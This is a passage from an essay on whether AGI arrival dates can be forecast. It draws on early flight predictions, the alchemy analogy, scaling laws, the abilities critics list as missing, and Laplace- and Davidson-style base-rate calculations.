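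The Wrights did this without a correct theory of why wings lift, which the mathematicians Wilhelm Kutta and Nikolai Zhukovsky were only then working out. The third premise of the flight analogy was that a predicted date has no basis without knowledge of the principles behind the goal. If "principles" means a theory, flight is a counterexample, since good measurements were enough to build the machine. The premise holds if the word means knowing what keeps the machine up and what steers it, but a forecaster can know that well before the science is complete.

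### What people predicted between 1890 and 1903

Langley, an astronomer who ran the Smithsonian Institution, made the most quantitative prediction. He tested surfaces on a large whirling arm and concluded in 1891 that one horsepower could sustain over 200 pounds in level flight. In 1897 he added that a real machine would achieve only a quarter to a half of that, which implies 50 to 100 pounds per horsepower. The Wright Flyer carried 60 pounds per horsepower, within this range. He also wrote, correctly, in 1891 that the remaining obstacles lay mostly in guiding a machine and landing it safely.

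In May 1896 one of Langley's unmanned steam-driven models, weighing about 30 pounds, flew more than half a mile over the Potomac. His full-size version crashed into the river on 7 October 1903 and again on 8 December. He had assumed that he could scale up a successful model directly, and put too much effort into the engine and too little into structure and control. In a statement printed as *The Langley Airship*, he had warned the public against "unfounded expectation" of immediate results.

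Maxim wrote in 1896 that his experiments left no question that a flying machine was possible without a balloon. He said the next problem was how to steer it, and he expected a gyroscope to help. He accepted that someone with more money might finish the work. Baden Baden-Powell, a British army officer active in the Aeronautical Society, had followed the work of Langley, Maxim and Lilienthal. In June 1896 he told a London newspaper that human flight would come "very soon", and it came within eight years.

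Octave Chanute, an American railway engineer, corresponded with nearly everyone in the field, and his team's 1896 biplane glider was the most advanced aircraft of its time. Yet by 1897 he doubted that powered flight was imminent. In *Anticipations* (1901), the novelist H. G. Wells expected a successful aeroplane long before 2000 and "very probably before 1950", citing the work of Langley, Lilienthal, Maxim, Chanute and the English glider pilot Percy Pilcher. He was correct, but his date was an outer limit, so it was of little use for planning a few years ahead.

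The sceptics included better-known scientists. In a December 1896 letter, Lord Kelvin, the leading British physicist of the day, declined to join the Aeronautical Society because he had not "the smallest molecule of faith" in any aerial navigation except ballooning. Yet according to Maxim, Kelvin had watched his experiments and had written that some of them showed conditions 20 to 50 times as favourable to flight as the accepted formulas implied. Kelvin could have accepted those results and still doubted that anyone would be able to control the machine, but he did not make that argument in his letter.

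Simon Newcomb, probably the most famous American astronomer, argued in 1901 that doubling every dimension of a flying machine increases its weight eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so a machine big enough to carry a man would need some new metal or new force. The geometry is correct, but it does not show at what size flight becomes impossible, and a heavier machine can get the extra lift it needs by flying faster, because lift grows with the square of speed. To find the limit, Newcomb needed data on engines and wings, some of which Langley and Maxim had already published. After Harry Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York in 1911, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* reminded readers of Newcomb's claim to have demonstrated that "no possible combination of known substances", machines and forces could carry people long distances through the air.

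Newspapers were blunter. The *Washington Post* declared on 24 December 1897 that "It is a fact that man can't fly", according to the FAA's *A Legacy of Greatness*. Two days after Langley's first crash, the *New York Times* ran the editorial *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*. Its writer supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to evolve into a good flier, and a bird with no wings ten thousand. From this he estimated that mathematicians and mechanics might produce a flying machine in one million to ten million years. He was joking, at least in part, but he used the method of a serious forecast, estimating a rate from a set of past cases. Natural selection was the wrong set, because engineers can test a wing one day and change it the next. The Wrights began assembling their Flyer on the day the editorial appeared, and it flew 69 days later.

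The best-known failed prediction is Wilbur Wright's. Accepting a medal in Paris on 5 November 1908, he said that in 1901 he had told Orville that men would not fly for fifty years (quoted in *Great Aviation Quotes*). Time gives the figure as a thousand years. In either version, the remark dates from the summer when the brothers' glider did not lift as they had calculated. The fifty-year version rests on Wilbur's memory seven years later, in a speech where he used it as a joke. The remark is reasonable evidence that he was discouraged, but weak evidence of what he would have said if asked for a careful estimate.

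### Yudkowsky's lesson, and how he chose his cases

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work full-time on the dangers of advanced AI, used Wilbur's remark in a general argument against waiting for a clear sign that AGI is close before working on its safety. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) starts with a 1968 experiment in which smoke seeped into a room while students filled in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm gets people moving mainly because it makes it socially safe to leave, and that AGI will never have one because every sign of it will remain open to dispute.

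Yudkowsky points out that Wilbur Wright said flight was fifty years away two years before he and his brother flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky argues that "I don't see how to do it" feels the same whether the invention is fifty years off or two, so an expert who says "decades" has told the listener very little. He is claiming a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning that experts would say "decades" about as often if AGI were near as if it were far. He does not conclude from this that AGI is near.

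He adds that an invention arrives when the best-informed people can build it, and most experts are not among them. At one conference, most of a panel of prominent AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two gave tentative answers. One named a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, and he did not expect AI to score 80 or 90% on it. Within months, a new method scored close to 70%.

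His historical cases are a biased sample, because both are inventions that arrived soon after somebody doubted them. People who said in 1850 that flight was decades away were right, but nobody collects their quotations because correct doubts are less interesting. A collection of failed doubts can show that experts are sometimes badly surprised, but not how often, and the likelihood ratio depends on that frequency.

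A reader's comment under the essay illustrates the problem with a twenty-sided die that is rolled until a 1 comes up. Before every roll, including the last, the correct expectation is that it will take another twenty. Similarly, if an invention has a steady 2% chance of arriving each year, the average wait is fifty years. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says "about fifty years" will see it arrive within two years about 4% of the time. Anyone who collects only those cases will have a set of forecasters who look foolish even though they all reasoned correctly.

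Fermi's case fits this reading rather well. According to his colleague Leo Szilard, Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when pressed, said he meant ten per cent. A later chain reaction does not prove that estimate wrong. Wilbur Wright's remark is harder to excuse, because he did not say that fifty years was the average.

A fairer test is to pick a year first and then look at what everyone working on the problem predicted. In 1896 Langley, Maxim and Baden-Powell were optimistic and Chanute was unsure, so the insiders as a group did not think flight was fifty years away. That counts against Yudkowsky's picture of experts who see nothing coming. But builders had been saying "soon" for about ninety years. Cayley said it in 1809, and in the 1840s William Henson and John Stringfellow planned an Aerial Transport Company around a steam aeroplane with a 150-foot wingspan, but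 never got even a 20-foot model into the air. So Yudkowsky is right that an expert's "decades" is weak evidence when given without supporting reasons, but the same is true of a builder's "soon".

The physical evidence changed between 1809 and 1896. Engines had become more than ten times lighter for their power, a man had repeatedly made long glides, and a steam-driven model had flown half a mile. Yudkowsky replies that these look like signs only in hindsight, and that people at the time could not tell which events mattered. He is partly right. The engineer and historian Lienhard describes a flying journal of 1902 and 1903 that is full of excitement, even about impossible designs, while the Wrights work out of view and are about to overtake everyone in it. But Langley in 1891 and Maxim in 1896 had already named control as the main remaining difficulty, without the benefit of hindsight. From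 what they had published, a careful reader in 1896 could have judged flight likely within a few decades and quite possible within one, but could not have predicted that it would come in 1903.

### The alchemists' own prediction

Alchemists were also right about their main goal: metals can turn into other metals. In 1901 Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy found that the radioactive metal thorium was changing into other elements by itself, and in 1941 physicists at Harvard made small amounts of radioactive gold from mercury. But an element's identity depends on the nucleus of its atoms, and furnaces and acids only rearrange the electrons around it, at energies roughly a million times too small to change the nucleus. Unlike the early glider pilots, alchemists could not have succeeded by improving their existing methods, so any date based on their progress would have been worthless. Making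 gold through nuclear reactions also costs far more than the gold is worth, so it has not brought the riches alchemists promised.

### Signs of a grounded prediction

The differences between the better and worse forecasts of flight suggest some signs of a good forecast to look for with other technologies. These signs are rules of thumb, since they come mostly from one technology that succeeded. Langley's career shows that a forecast can have several of them and still be wrong.

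1. The forecaster has broken the goal into parts and can name the ones that remain unsolved. Langley could do this in 1891. Damian, with his hen feathers, could not. Cayley could too, so this sign is not enough to support a date.

2. Someone has measured the main obstacle and worked out how far the measurement has to move. Pounds per horsepower was such a measure, and it explains why 1809 was too early. It misled people about the 1890s because control had no comparable number. A measure also has to belong to the right method: to borrow Brooks's comparison, better and better aeroplanes would never have reached the Moon.

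3. Partial versions already work, at something near the scale that matters. Lilienthal's glides carried a man. Langley's model carried nobody, and its success did not transfer to the full-size machine, which was about 52 feet long against the model's 13.

4. Other people can check the forecaster's numbers and correct them. The Wrights found that their calculated lift was wrong because their gliders and their wind tunnel gave a different answer. Nobody could have corrected Bacon's wise man.

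5. The past cases behind the forecast developed in the same way as the thing it predicts. The *New York Times* writer took a rate from the evolution of birds and applied it to engineers.

6. The range of dates is as wide as the forecaster's ignorance. Wells knew that several capable people were making progress and did not know what they still lacked, so he allowed half a century. Wilbur Wright, after one bad summer, ruled out the same half-century altogether.

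## Whether today's AI researchers are in the alchemists' position

The history of flight is evidence against the idea that nobody can predict when an invention will arrive without a full theory of it. Whether today's AI researchers are more like the alchemists or more like Lilienthal and Langley is a separate question. A list of resemblances won't answer it, because anyone can find some resemblance to either group. Philosophers have developed better ways to judge an analogy.

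### How philosophers judge an analogy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), by the philosopher Paul Bartha, sets out the usual form of an argument from analogy. Two things are alike in certain known respects, and one has a further feature, so the other probably has it too. For example, in 1785 Thomas Reid noted that the other planets orbit the sun as the Earth does, and that several have moons. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think that living things inhabit those planets.

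In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes called the known similarities between two things the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy. The neutral analogy covers whatever is true of the first thing and still unknown of the second. Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, took up these terms in the 1960s and compared the two things in a table. Each row shows whether they are alike in some respect, and each column shows how one thing's features are connected. Hesse thought a good argument depended on those connections between features. To argue from Earth to Mars, Reid needed some reason to think that having a moon helps a planet support life.

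Without such a reason, counting similarities can mislead. Microbes live in the frozen lakes of Antarctica, so perhaps they could live on Mars. Mars today is more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was. But cold makes life harder, so the argument is stronger for the warmer Mars.

Hesse required the connections to be causal. Bartha finds this too strict, because in 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory and predicted, without knowing any cause, that metal points would attract lightning too. Bartha instead requires a clear connection between the shared features and the conclusion in the familiar case, and no known difference in the new case that would break that connection.

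The flight analogy assumes that an alchemist's predicted date for flight was worthless. It may have been worthless because he had no theory of flight, or because his methods could never have produced a flying machine, however long he kept at them. To extend the analogy to AI researchers, a critic has to show either that they also lack a theory and that this makes their dates worthless, or that today's AI is the wrong kind of machine.

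### The alchemist's workshop and the AI laboratory

AI companies are working on the technology they predict, whereas alchemists who predicted flight were usually not working on flight. An alchemist trying to make gold is therefore a fairer comparison.

| | Alchemist | AI laboratory in 2026 | Kind of analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working prototypes | Quicksilver and coloured solutions, but no gold | Systems that write software and prove theorems, but no agreed AGI | Neutral |
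| Measurement | A reliable test for gold, but no measure of getting closer | Many measures of progress, but no agreed test for AGI | Negative |
| Theory | A detailed theory of metals, which was false | Formulas for one measure of performance, but no theory of which abilities will appear | Partly positive |
| Feedback from failure | Slow, with recipes in code | Fast, with some results kept secret | Mostly negative |
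| Investment | Rulers' money | Companies' and investors' money | Positive |

AI researchers can measure progress better than alchemists could, but alchemists had a clearer test of success. Goldsmiths could test gold by fire, so an alchemist who had failed could find out. No test could show that lead was halfway to becoming gold, because no such state exists. AI researchers have hundreds of tests that show improvement, but they disagree about what result would show that they had achieved artificial general intelligence.

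Alchemists are also a poor example of people without a theory, because many believed that all metals were mixtures of sulphur and mercury in different proportions. This made it reasonable to expect that adjusting the proportions would turn one metal into another. The theory misled them, and without it they would have had less reason to persist. AI researchers would be in a similar position if a false belief made their present approach look promising. The most likely candidate is the belief that bigger models trained on more tasks will eventually do everything people can.

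Alchemy and AI research have both attracted lavish funding, but that is little evidence of when AGI will arrive. Farrell recalls Rudolf II, the Holy Roman Emperor who squandered his realm's money looking for the philosopher's stone. A large budget speeds up research only if the method can work. The US War Department gave Langley $50,000 for his aeroplane, while the Wrights spent about $1,000 of their own money. Funding can even slow progress by drawing people away from better ideas. François Chollet, who co-founded a prize for AI that can solve unfamiliar puzzles, holds that OpenAI set back progress to AGI "by five to 10 years", a remark reprinted by Afifi-Sabet (2026) in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. He was complaining about the industry's excessive focus on LLMs, so his remark supports this point only if LLMs are the wrong method.

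The row on prototypes is the hardest to fill in. Alchemists got quicksilver by heating cinnabar, a red ore that already contains mercury. This was impressive and useful, but it did not turn one metal into another, so it was not a partial success at making gold, whereas Lilienthal's glides were a partial success at flying. Critics and forecasters disagree about whether an AI system's writing a program or proving a theorem is more like the quicksilver or the glides.

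### Alchemy as an accusation

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus brought alchemy into the debate with *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation. He described a recurring pattern of early success, great optimism and then a stall. One much-praised chess program lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in the ten years since the first mechanical dictionary was built, with little to show for it. Dreyfus wrote that alchemists had been so successful at distilling quicksilver from what looked like dirt that, after centuries of failure, they still refused to believe that chemistry could not turn lead into gold.

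Dreyfus also parodied the AI researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who had written that no evidence or proof showed an insurmountable obstacle between their programs and human intelligence. He changed a few words to turn their statement into a fifteenth-century appeal for more work on the philosopher's stone. The parody is fair, because the lack of a proof that something is impossible does not show that it is close.

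Dreyfus argued that progress had stalled because people think in three ways that a digital computer can't reproduce. A chess player is vaguely aware of the whole board, and this awareness draws attention to a promising area without the player counting moves. People can tell what is essential in a problem from what is incidental. They also use context to narrow down what an ambiguous sentence means without first making it fully precise. A digital computer works in discrete, definite steps, so Dreyfus expected it to do worst at open-ended activities such as using everyday language. He thought these would need machines that were not digital.

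Seymour Papert of MIT answered Dreyfus in a January 1968 draft, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. One chapter, "Liars?", discusses the charge that AI researchers had hidden their difficulties. By then MIT's chess program had beaten Dreyfus.

On language, Dreyfus was right that writing down rules for intelligent behaviour would not work, but wrong to conclude that digital computers would not work either. The rules that researchers were writing in 1965 never produced a program that could hold an ordinary conversation. LLMs run on digital computers and can hold one, and they cope with a great deal of ambiguity, but nobody wrote their rules for them. Anyone who took Dreyfus's advice and ignored forecasts of near dates would still have been right for more than half a century.

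Terry Winograd, a computer scientist known for a program that followed English instructions about toy blocks, accepted the comparison in 1977. He agreed that AI researchers were mixing things together to see what happened, without satisfactory theories. But he did not see the comparison as a condemnation, because the alchemists' practical experience gave later chemists much of the data they started from. His version supports optimism about the field but casts doubt on forecasts of imminent success, since the alchemists' data took centuries to turn into chemistry.

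Ali Rahimi revived the word "alchemy" in December 2017, in a speech accepting an award at NIPS, the main machine-learning conference. He meant that researchers were relying on more and more tricks that worked well but that they understood poorly. *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?* (Hutson, 2018) reports that Rahimi and his collaborators followed up with a paper that gave examples and proposed remedies. Their complaint was separate from the concerns that researchers failed to repeat each other's results and that nobody could explain a particular decision by an AI system.

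Rahimi granted that the methods worked, so his complaint does little to support doubts that AGI is near. It matters more where tests can't show whether something works. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a post on the dispute, also likens cryptography before the modern theory of Claude Shannon, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman to alchemy. A cipher can pass every test its designer thinks of and still fail against a cleverer attacker. Testing whether an AI system is safe partly involves the same problem, but someone can check whether it can write a working program by running the program.

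### What people can build and predict without a theory

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thought the charge of alchemy was insulting and wrong. He argued in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that inventions have nearly always come before the theory that explains them. People made telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He compared complaining that AI researchers lack a theory to criticising James Watt for not being Sadi Carnot. He also thought this attitude had led researchers to make the mistake of abandoning neural networks for more than ten years, because nobody could prove that training them would work, even though it did in practice.

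LeCun's examples show that people can build a machine without a theory of it. But he lists only inventions that worked, so the examples are poor evidence of how often this happens, and an alchemist could have made the same argument. Yudkowsky's collection of failed doubts has the same fault.

Steam engines are a more helpful example of whether people can *predict* without a theory. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, but Carnot did not publish the founding work of thermodynamics until 1824. Before then, engineers were already measuring how much water an engine could lift for each bushel of coal. From 1811 a monthly report gave this figure for engines at mines in Cornwall, and the average roughly tripled over the next thirty years. Anyone could have extended that trend a few years ahead without knowing any thermodynamics. But the trend did not show what people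 would do with better engines, or where improvement would have to stop, which requires Carnot's theory.

AI researchers have something similar in scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. They predict an LLM's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. LLMs read text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a model gives the correct next token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, and its overall loss is the average. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula:

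L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the number of tokens in its training text. The 1.69 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion adjustable values and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives a loss of about 1.94. Making both ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much computing and lowers the loss to about 1.81. That means the typical probability the model gives the correct token rises from about 14% to 16%.

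Other people can check such a formula, as Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues did in 2024. They refitted the published data and got different constants, which make the same improvement more than a quarter smaller. This correction took two years, while Smeaton's wrong figure for air pressure stayed in use for more than a century.

But a rise from 14% to 16% does not show what the larger model will be able to do. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that it had predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing. It had also predicted the model's success rate on a set of programming problems. Other abilities were a surprise. On a test of judging whether a bet had been wise given the odds, whatever its outcome, larger models had been doing worse until GPT-4 did well. Companies now also train models on tasks with checkable answers, and a formula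 for how well a model predicts text does not cover what it learns from those tasks.

AI researchers have much better measurements than any alchemist had, but they still know too little to predict when AGI will arrive. Loss is a measure of progress toward AGI, as an engine's weight per horsepower was for flight, except that nobody knows how low it must be. The lack of a theory relating loss to AGI is a good reason to distrust a precise date, but a much weaker reason to reject a forecast based on abilities people have measured directly.

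The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, would say that such formulas measure the wrong thing. He has compared people who hope to build AGI before they understand how it works to people who expect a skyscraper to fly once it is tall enough. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in shortened form, he is certain that AGI is possible, because the laws of physics allow a general-purpose computer to imitate any physical object, including a brain, given enough time and memory. But he thinks the ability to create new explanations sets people apart, and that nobody knows how they do it. He therefore judged that AGI research had made no progress in six decades. Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* lists the points of a talk in which Deutsch also said that progress in AI is not progress in AGI.

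No skyscraper can fly at any height, so Deutsch's skyscraper comparison fits LLMs only if they create no new explanations at any size. That was easier to believe in 2012 than it is now, because AI systems have since proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Deutsch could reply that proving someone else's conjecture is not the same as noticing that something needs explaining.

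His own argument about apes is more of a problem for him. He reasons that because humans create explanations and chimpanzees do not, the information needed to do so must lie in the relatively few differences between their DNA. He concludes that a single idea may be all that is missing. But someone could have that idea next year, so the argument doesn't support a distant date. And one well-known difference is that the human brain is about three times as large, which is just the sort of difference he mocks in his skyscraper remark.

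### Better aeroplanes and the Moon

LeCun has since become one of the best-known critics of the view that LLMs will lead to human-level AI. This is compatible with thinking that engineers don't need a theory, since they could still be building the wrong machine.

Brooks gives the fullest version of that argument. He compares AI research from 1956 onwards to the age of balloons, kites and gliders, and the later arrival of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) to the light engine that made powered flight possible. He expects AI to change the world as much as aeroplanes did. But he compares achieving human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon, which takes rockets, and rockets use different principles from aeroplanes.

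Brooks says that he held the belief first and looked for an analogy afterwards. He adds that in surveys he usually predicts a wait ten or twenty times longer than the next most pessimistic person does. So the analogy explains his view clearly, but it is not independent evidence for it.

The analogy also gives less support to a long wait than Brooks suggests. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the basic rocket equation in 1903, the year the Wrights flew, and people walked on the Moon 66 years later. In 1957 aeroplanes were no use for reaching the Moon, yet the first landing was only twelve years away. Someone who watched only aeroplanes would have learned nothing about whether the landing was near or far off. If Brooks is right that AGI needs a different invention, progress in LLMs should not make anyone expect AGI sooner, but that invention could still come early.

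He makes a better point about the depth of the "gravity well", meaning how hard it is to get away from a planet. To leave the Earth, a rocket has to reach about 11.2 kilometres per second. Tsiolkovsky's equation implies that if its exhaust leaves at 4.5 kilometres per second, the fuelled rocket must weigh e^(11.2/4.5), or about 12, times as much as the empty one, even without air resistance. A planet of the same density and twice the diameter has twice the escape speed, which raises the ratio to about 145. At four times the diameter, the case Brooks considers, it is more than 20,000. A modest mistake about the planet's size can therefore be the difference between a difficult project and a hopeless one. If AGI is like this, a forecaster should spread probability over a very wide range of dates, including near ones in case AGI turns out to be comparatively easy.

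A commenter on the post points out a more important difference. Many useful machines lie between today's AI and a human mind, whereas nothing useful lies between an aeroplane and the Moon. The commenter prefers to compare AI researchers with chemists, who gradually made more and more of the molecules of living things, which people had once thought required a special vital force. But the commenter concedes that useful intermediate machines can also encourage people to keep extending an approach that cannot reach the goal, like building longer ladders to the Moon. One way to tell whether this is happening is to see whether improvements to the present kind of machine keep producing abilities that critics had thought it could not have.

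### The lists of missing abilities

Critics have made many claims that can be put to this test. A typical list from the last few years includes six abilities that supposedly need fundamental breakthroughs: planning a task made of smaller tasks, handling unfamiliar problems, learning from video, being reliable, learning continually and learning from few examples.

AI can now largely handle the planning needed for work on a computer. AI agents finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, which requires dividing the job into parts, keeping track of them and changing course when one fails. Planning in the physical world is less advanced. Fetching bread from an untidy kitchen, for example, is still hard for a robot.

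The general claim that these systems can't handle anything outside their training data has also become hard to defend, because a proof that no mathematician had found was not in that data. Critics can still argue that success in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, does not carry over to everyday situations.

Video looked harder to predict than text because text is already divided into words, while a single pixel means nothing on its own and the number of possible next frames is enormous. Engineers got around this by compressing video into larger units and training models to predict those, and models now produce convincing video. It is less clear how well they understand the physical events they depict.

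Reliability has improved but remains a problem. If an agent gets each step of a job right 99% of the time and can't recover from mistakes, it will complete a 100-step job only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will complete the job about 90% of the time, but going from 99% to 99.9% means eliminating nine out of ten errors. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said he didn't expect LLMs to disappoint economically, but that if they did, the most likely reason would be reliability. Time horizons usually assume a 50% success rate, which is too low for work such as accounting.

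LLMs still lack continual learning. Their adjustable values normally stop changing when training ends, so they do not learn from their work as a person does. On 25 July 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "We are now, like, in the singularity", meaning the point at which AI progress accelerates out of control. Six days later, the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) answered that AI could not yet learn "on the run" or make itself smarter. The claim about learning still holds, but the one about self-improvement is weaker since METR estimated in November that AI accounted for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, although people there still direct the work.

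Companies work around a model's lack of memory between sessions by letting it keep notes, giving it long documents to read and releasing a new version every few months. The notes and documents are enough for many jobs, but nobody has shown that they are enough for work that depends on judgement built up over years.

Data efficiency also remains on the list. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens. That is about 100,000 times as much language as a child has heard or read by age thirteen, which is perhaps 100 million words. DeepMind's program for the computer game StarCraft II started by imitating 971,000 games between people. At ten minutes a game, one person would need about 18 years of nonstop play to match that. A trained LLM can pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, so the inefficiency lies mainly in the original training.

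Most of the abilities that have been removed from the list concern what a system can do after training, while the two that clearly remain concern how it learns. This fits Brooks's argument fairly well, because a different kind of machine would differ most in how it learns. How much inefficient learning matters depends on the milestone. A company can train one model at enormous expense and run millions of copies, so inefficient learning does not stop it from automating jobs that produce plenty of data. AI research is close to the best case for this, since experiments run on computers and produce data quickly. An AGI that has to learn an unfamiliar office's booking system in a few days would need to learn from little data.

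Brooks could also say that today's systems are no longer plain aeroplanes, since they combine text prediction with tools and long training on tasks. In that case, engineers have invented part of the rocket within about six years of his post. If the systems are still aeroplanes, they have climbed higher than most critics expected. Neither reading refutes him, but both make "a long, long time" harder to defend than when he wrote it.

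### Whether anyone has to say how to build it

Anandi Hattiangadi's argument rests only on the premise that nobody can state the operations by which a machine would build something smarter than people. Häggström, who works at the same institute in Stockholm, compares this with a passage he likes by the essayist Nassim Taleb. In Taleb's example, a Stone Age planner who wanted to predict the future would have had to predict the wheel, but anyone who could describe a wheel would already have known how to make one.

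Häggström accepts Taleb's conclusion that people should be humble about predicting inventions, but he rejects Hattiangadi's conclusion, based on the same idea, that they can dismiss the prospect of imminent artificial general intelligence (AGI). Her conclusion could mean that the probability of AGI by 2030 is negligible, or that people should ignore the possibility whatever its probability. Häggström thinks her argument establishes neither.

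In every year before an invention arrives, nobody has yet shown how to build it. That was true of the aeroplane in 1809 and in 1899, and of the philosopher's stone in every year that anyone looked for it. The observation is about equally probable whether the invention is four years away, four hundred years away or impossible, so its likelihood ratio is close to one and it should hardly change anyone's estimate. Anyone who dismissed forecasts on this basis would have dismissed forecasts of every past invention until somebody made it. They would also have been right most of the time, because most years pass without a given invention arriving.

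Hattiangadi's premise has a further weakness when applied to machine learning. Nobody specified the operations by which an LLM translates French. Engineers wrote a training procedure that found them, and researchers are still trying to work out what they are. Natural selection also produced human intelligence without anyone specifying it. Builders of a smarter machine may need only a procedure that finds the right operations and a way to score its attempts. Scoring is a real difficulty, because it is much harder to judge whether a research programme was worth pursuing than to check a proof, but it is a narrower problem than having no idea what to build.

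A more modest version of her argument still holds. Someone who says that AI smarter than people is *likely* by 2030 has no blueprint for it, and so needs to explain what else supports the forecast. Häggström accepts this and recommends technical studies of recursive self-improvement by Eth and Davidson and by Chan and colleagues, though he grants that they contain some speculation.

He also objects to the consequences of adopting her standard. If nobody may reason about a technology before it exists, the only way to learn about it is to build it and see what happens. That worked for aeroplanes, because after Lilienthal's fatal glider crash other people studied his results and improved on them. Häggström doubts that anyone would be left to do the same after a failure with superintelligence.

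## Choosing and calculating a base rate

People have been trying to build AGI for 70 years without success. One more year of failure is weak evidence, but a long run of failures should lower the estimated chance of success. In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to calculate by how much. He used the example of estimating how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, knowing only that it has risen every day so far. The same method can be applied to AGI, with years of failure in place of sunrises.

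### Laplace's rule of succession

One way to calculate a base rate is to treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance *p* of producing AGI. Following Laplace, we can assume that every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

1. Choose *p* by drawing a random number between 0 and 1. Then draw another number for each year, and count the year as a success if its number is lower than *p*. Every year now has a chance *p* of success.
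2. The first *n* years all fail only if *p* is the lowest of the *n* + 1 numbers. Each number is equally likely to be the lowest, so the chance of this is 1/(*n* + 1).
3. In the same way, the first *n* + *m* years all fail with a chance of 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing this by 1/(*n* + 1) gives the chance that the next *m* years fail, given that the first *n* did. It is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).

So after *n* failures, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is:

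1 − (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

AI began as a field with a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, which makes 70 years without AGI by the end of 2026. The chance of AGI in the four years from 2027 to 2030 is then 1 − 71/75, or about 5%.

In 2012, a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and researchers began moving to deep learning. Someone could object that most research before then was a different activity. Counting from 2012 leaves only 14 failures and raises the chance to 1 − 15/19, or about 21%.

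Someone else could object to counting years, because far more people work on AI now than in 1956. If a trial is instead a small, fixed unit of research effort, and effort has always grown by 20% a year, then the total effort so far also grows by 20% a year. By the end of 2030 it will be 1.2^4, or about 2.07, times what it is today. With so many trials, the 1s in the formula barely affect the result, and the chance of AGI by then is 1 − 1/2.07, or about 52%.

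The answers differ so much because the formula simplifies to *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1), which is very nearly the share of all trials up to 2030 that are still to come. That share is four of 74 years, four of 18 years, or more than half of all AI research done by 2030, depending on how trials are counted. The result depends mainly on when the count starts and whether trials come faster over time, and neither can be determined from the formula. The size of the unit hardly matters, since counting 840 failed months instead of 70 failed years still gives about 5%.

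The 52% has a fault, which is that the same calculation would have given that figure in 1990 for the following four years, and would still give it after a thousand years of failure, as long as effort kept growing. A commenter on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI Timelines* makes a similar argument by counting people. If the number of people interested in AGI's date keeps doubling, about half of those who ever wonder about it before it arrives will do so during the last doubling. Anyone wondering now should therefore expect AGI within about one doubling. But people at every earlier doubling could have reasoned the same way, and most of them would have been wrong.

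### Davidson's version

The calculation from 1956 is also flawed, because Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success on the first trial. Someone using it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance of arriving within ten. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, compares this to guessing that a month-old building will stand for about another month. People already know that most buildings last longer than that and that ambitious research rarely succeeds in its first year.

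He therefore replaces the 50% with a lower "first-trial probability", the chance a sensible person would have given the first year of effort before it began. If that is 1/*N*, the chance of success in the next *m* trials after *n* failures is:

*m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. Success has an even chance of coming within the first *N* − 1 trials, which makes *N* easier to judge. Davidson's best guess for *N* is 300, and he thinks anything from 100 to 1,000 is reasonable. If *N* is 300, the chance of AGI in 2027–2030 is 4/373, or 1.1%.

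He defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. He deliberately ignores what AI systems can do, and asks what someone should have believed in 2021 if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and since then had heard only how much effort went into AI each year and that AGI had not arrived.

The calculation depends on three other choices. One is how quickly failure should lower the estimate. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the formula above lowers the yearly chance to 1/150 after 50 failures. Someone who started out very sure how hard AGI was would lower it only slightly, to perhaps 1/105, while someone who thought AGI was either very easy or very hard might lower it to 1/600. Davidson considers a drop to between 1/200 and 1/150 the most reasonable.

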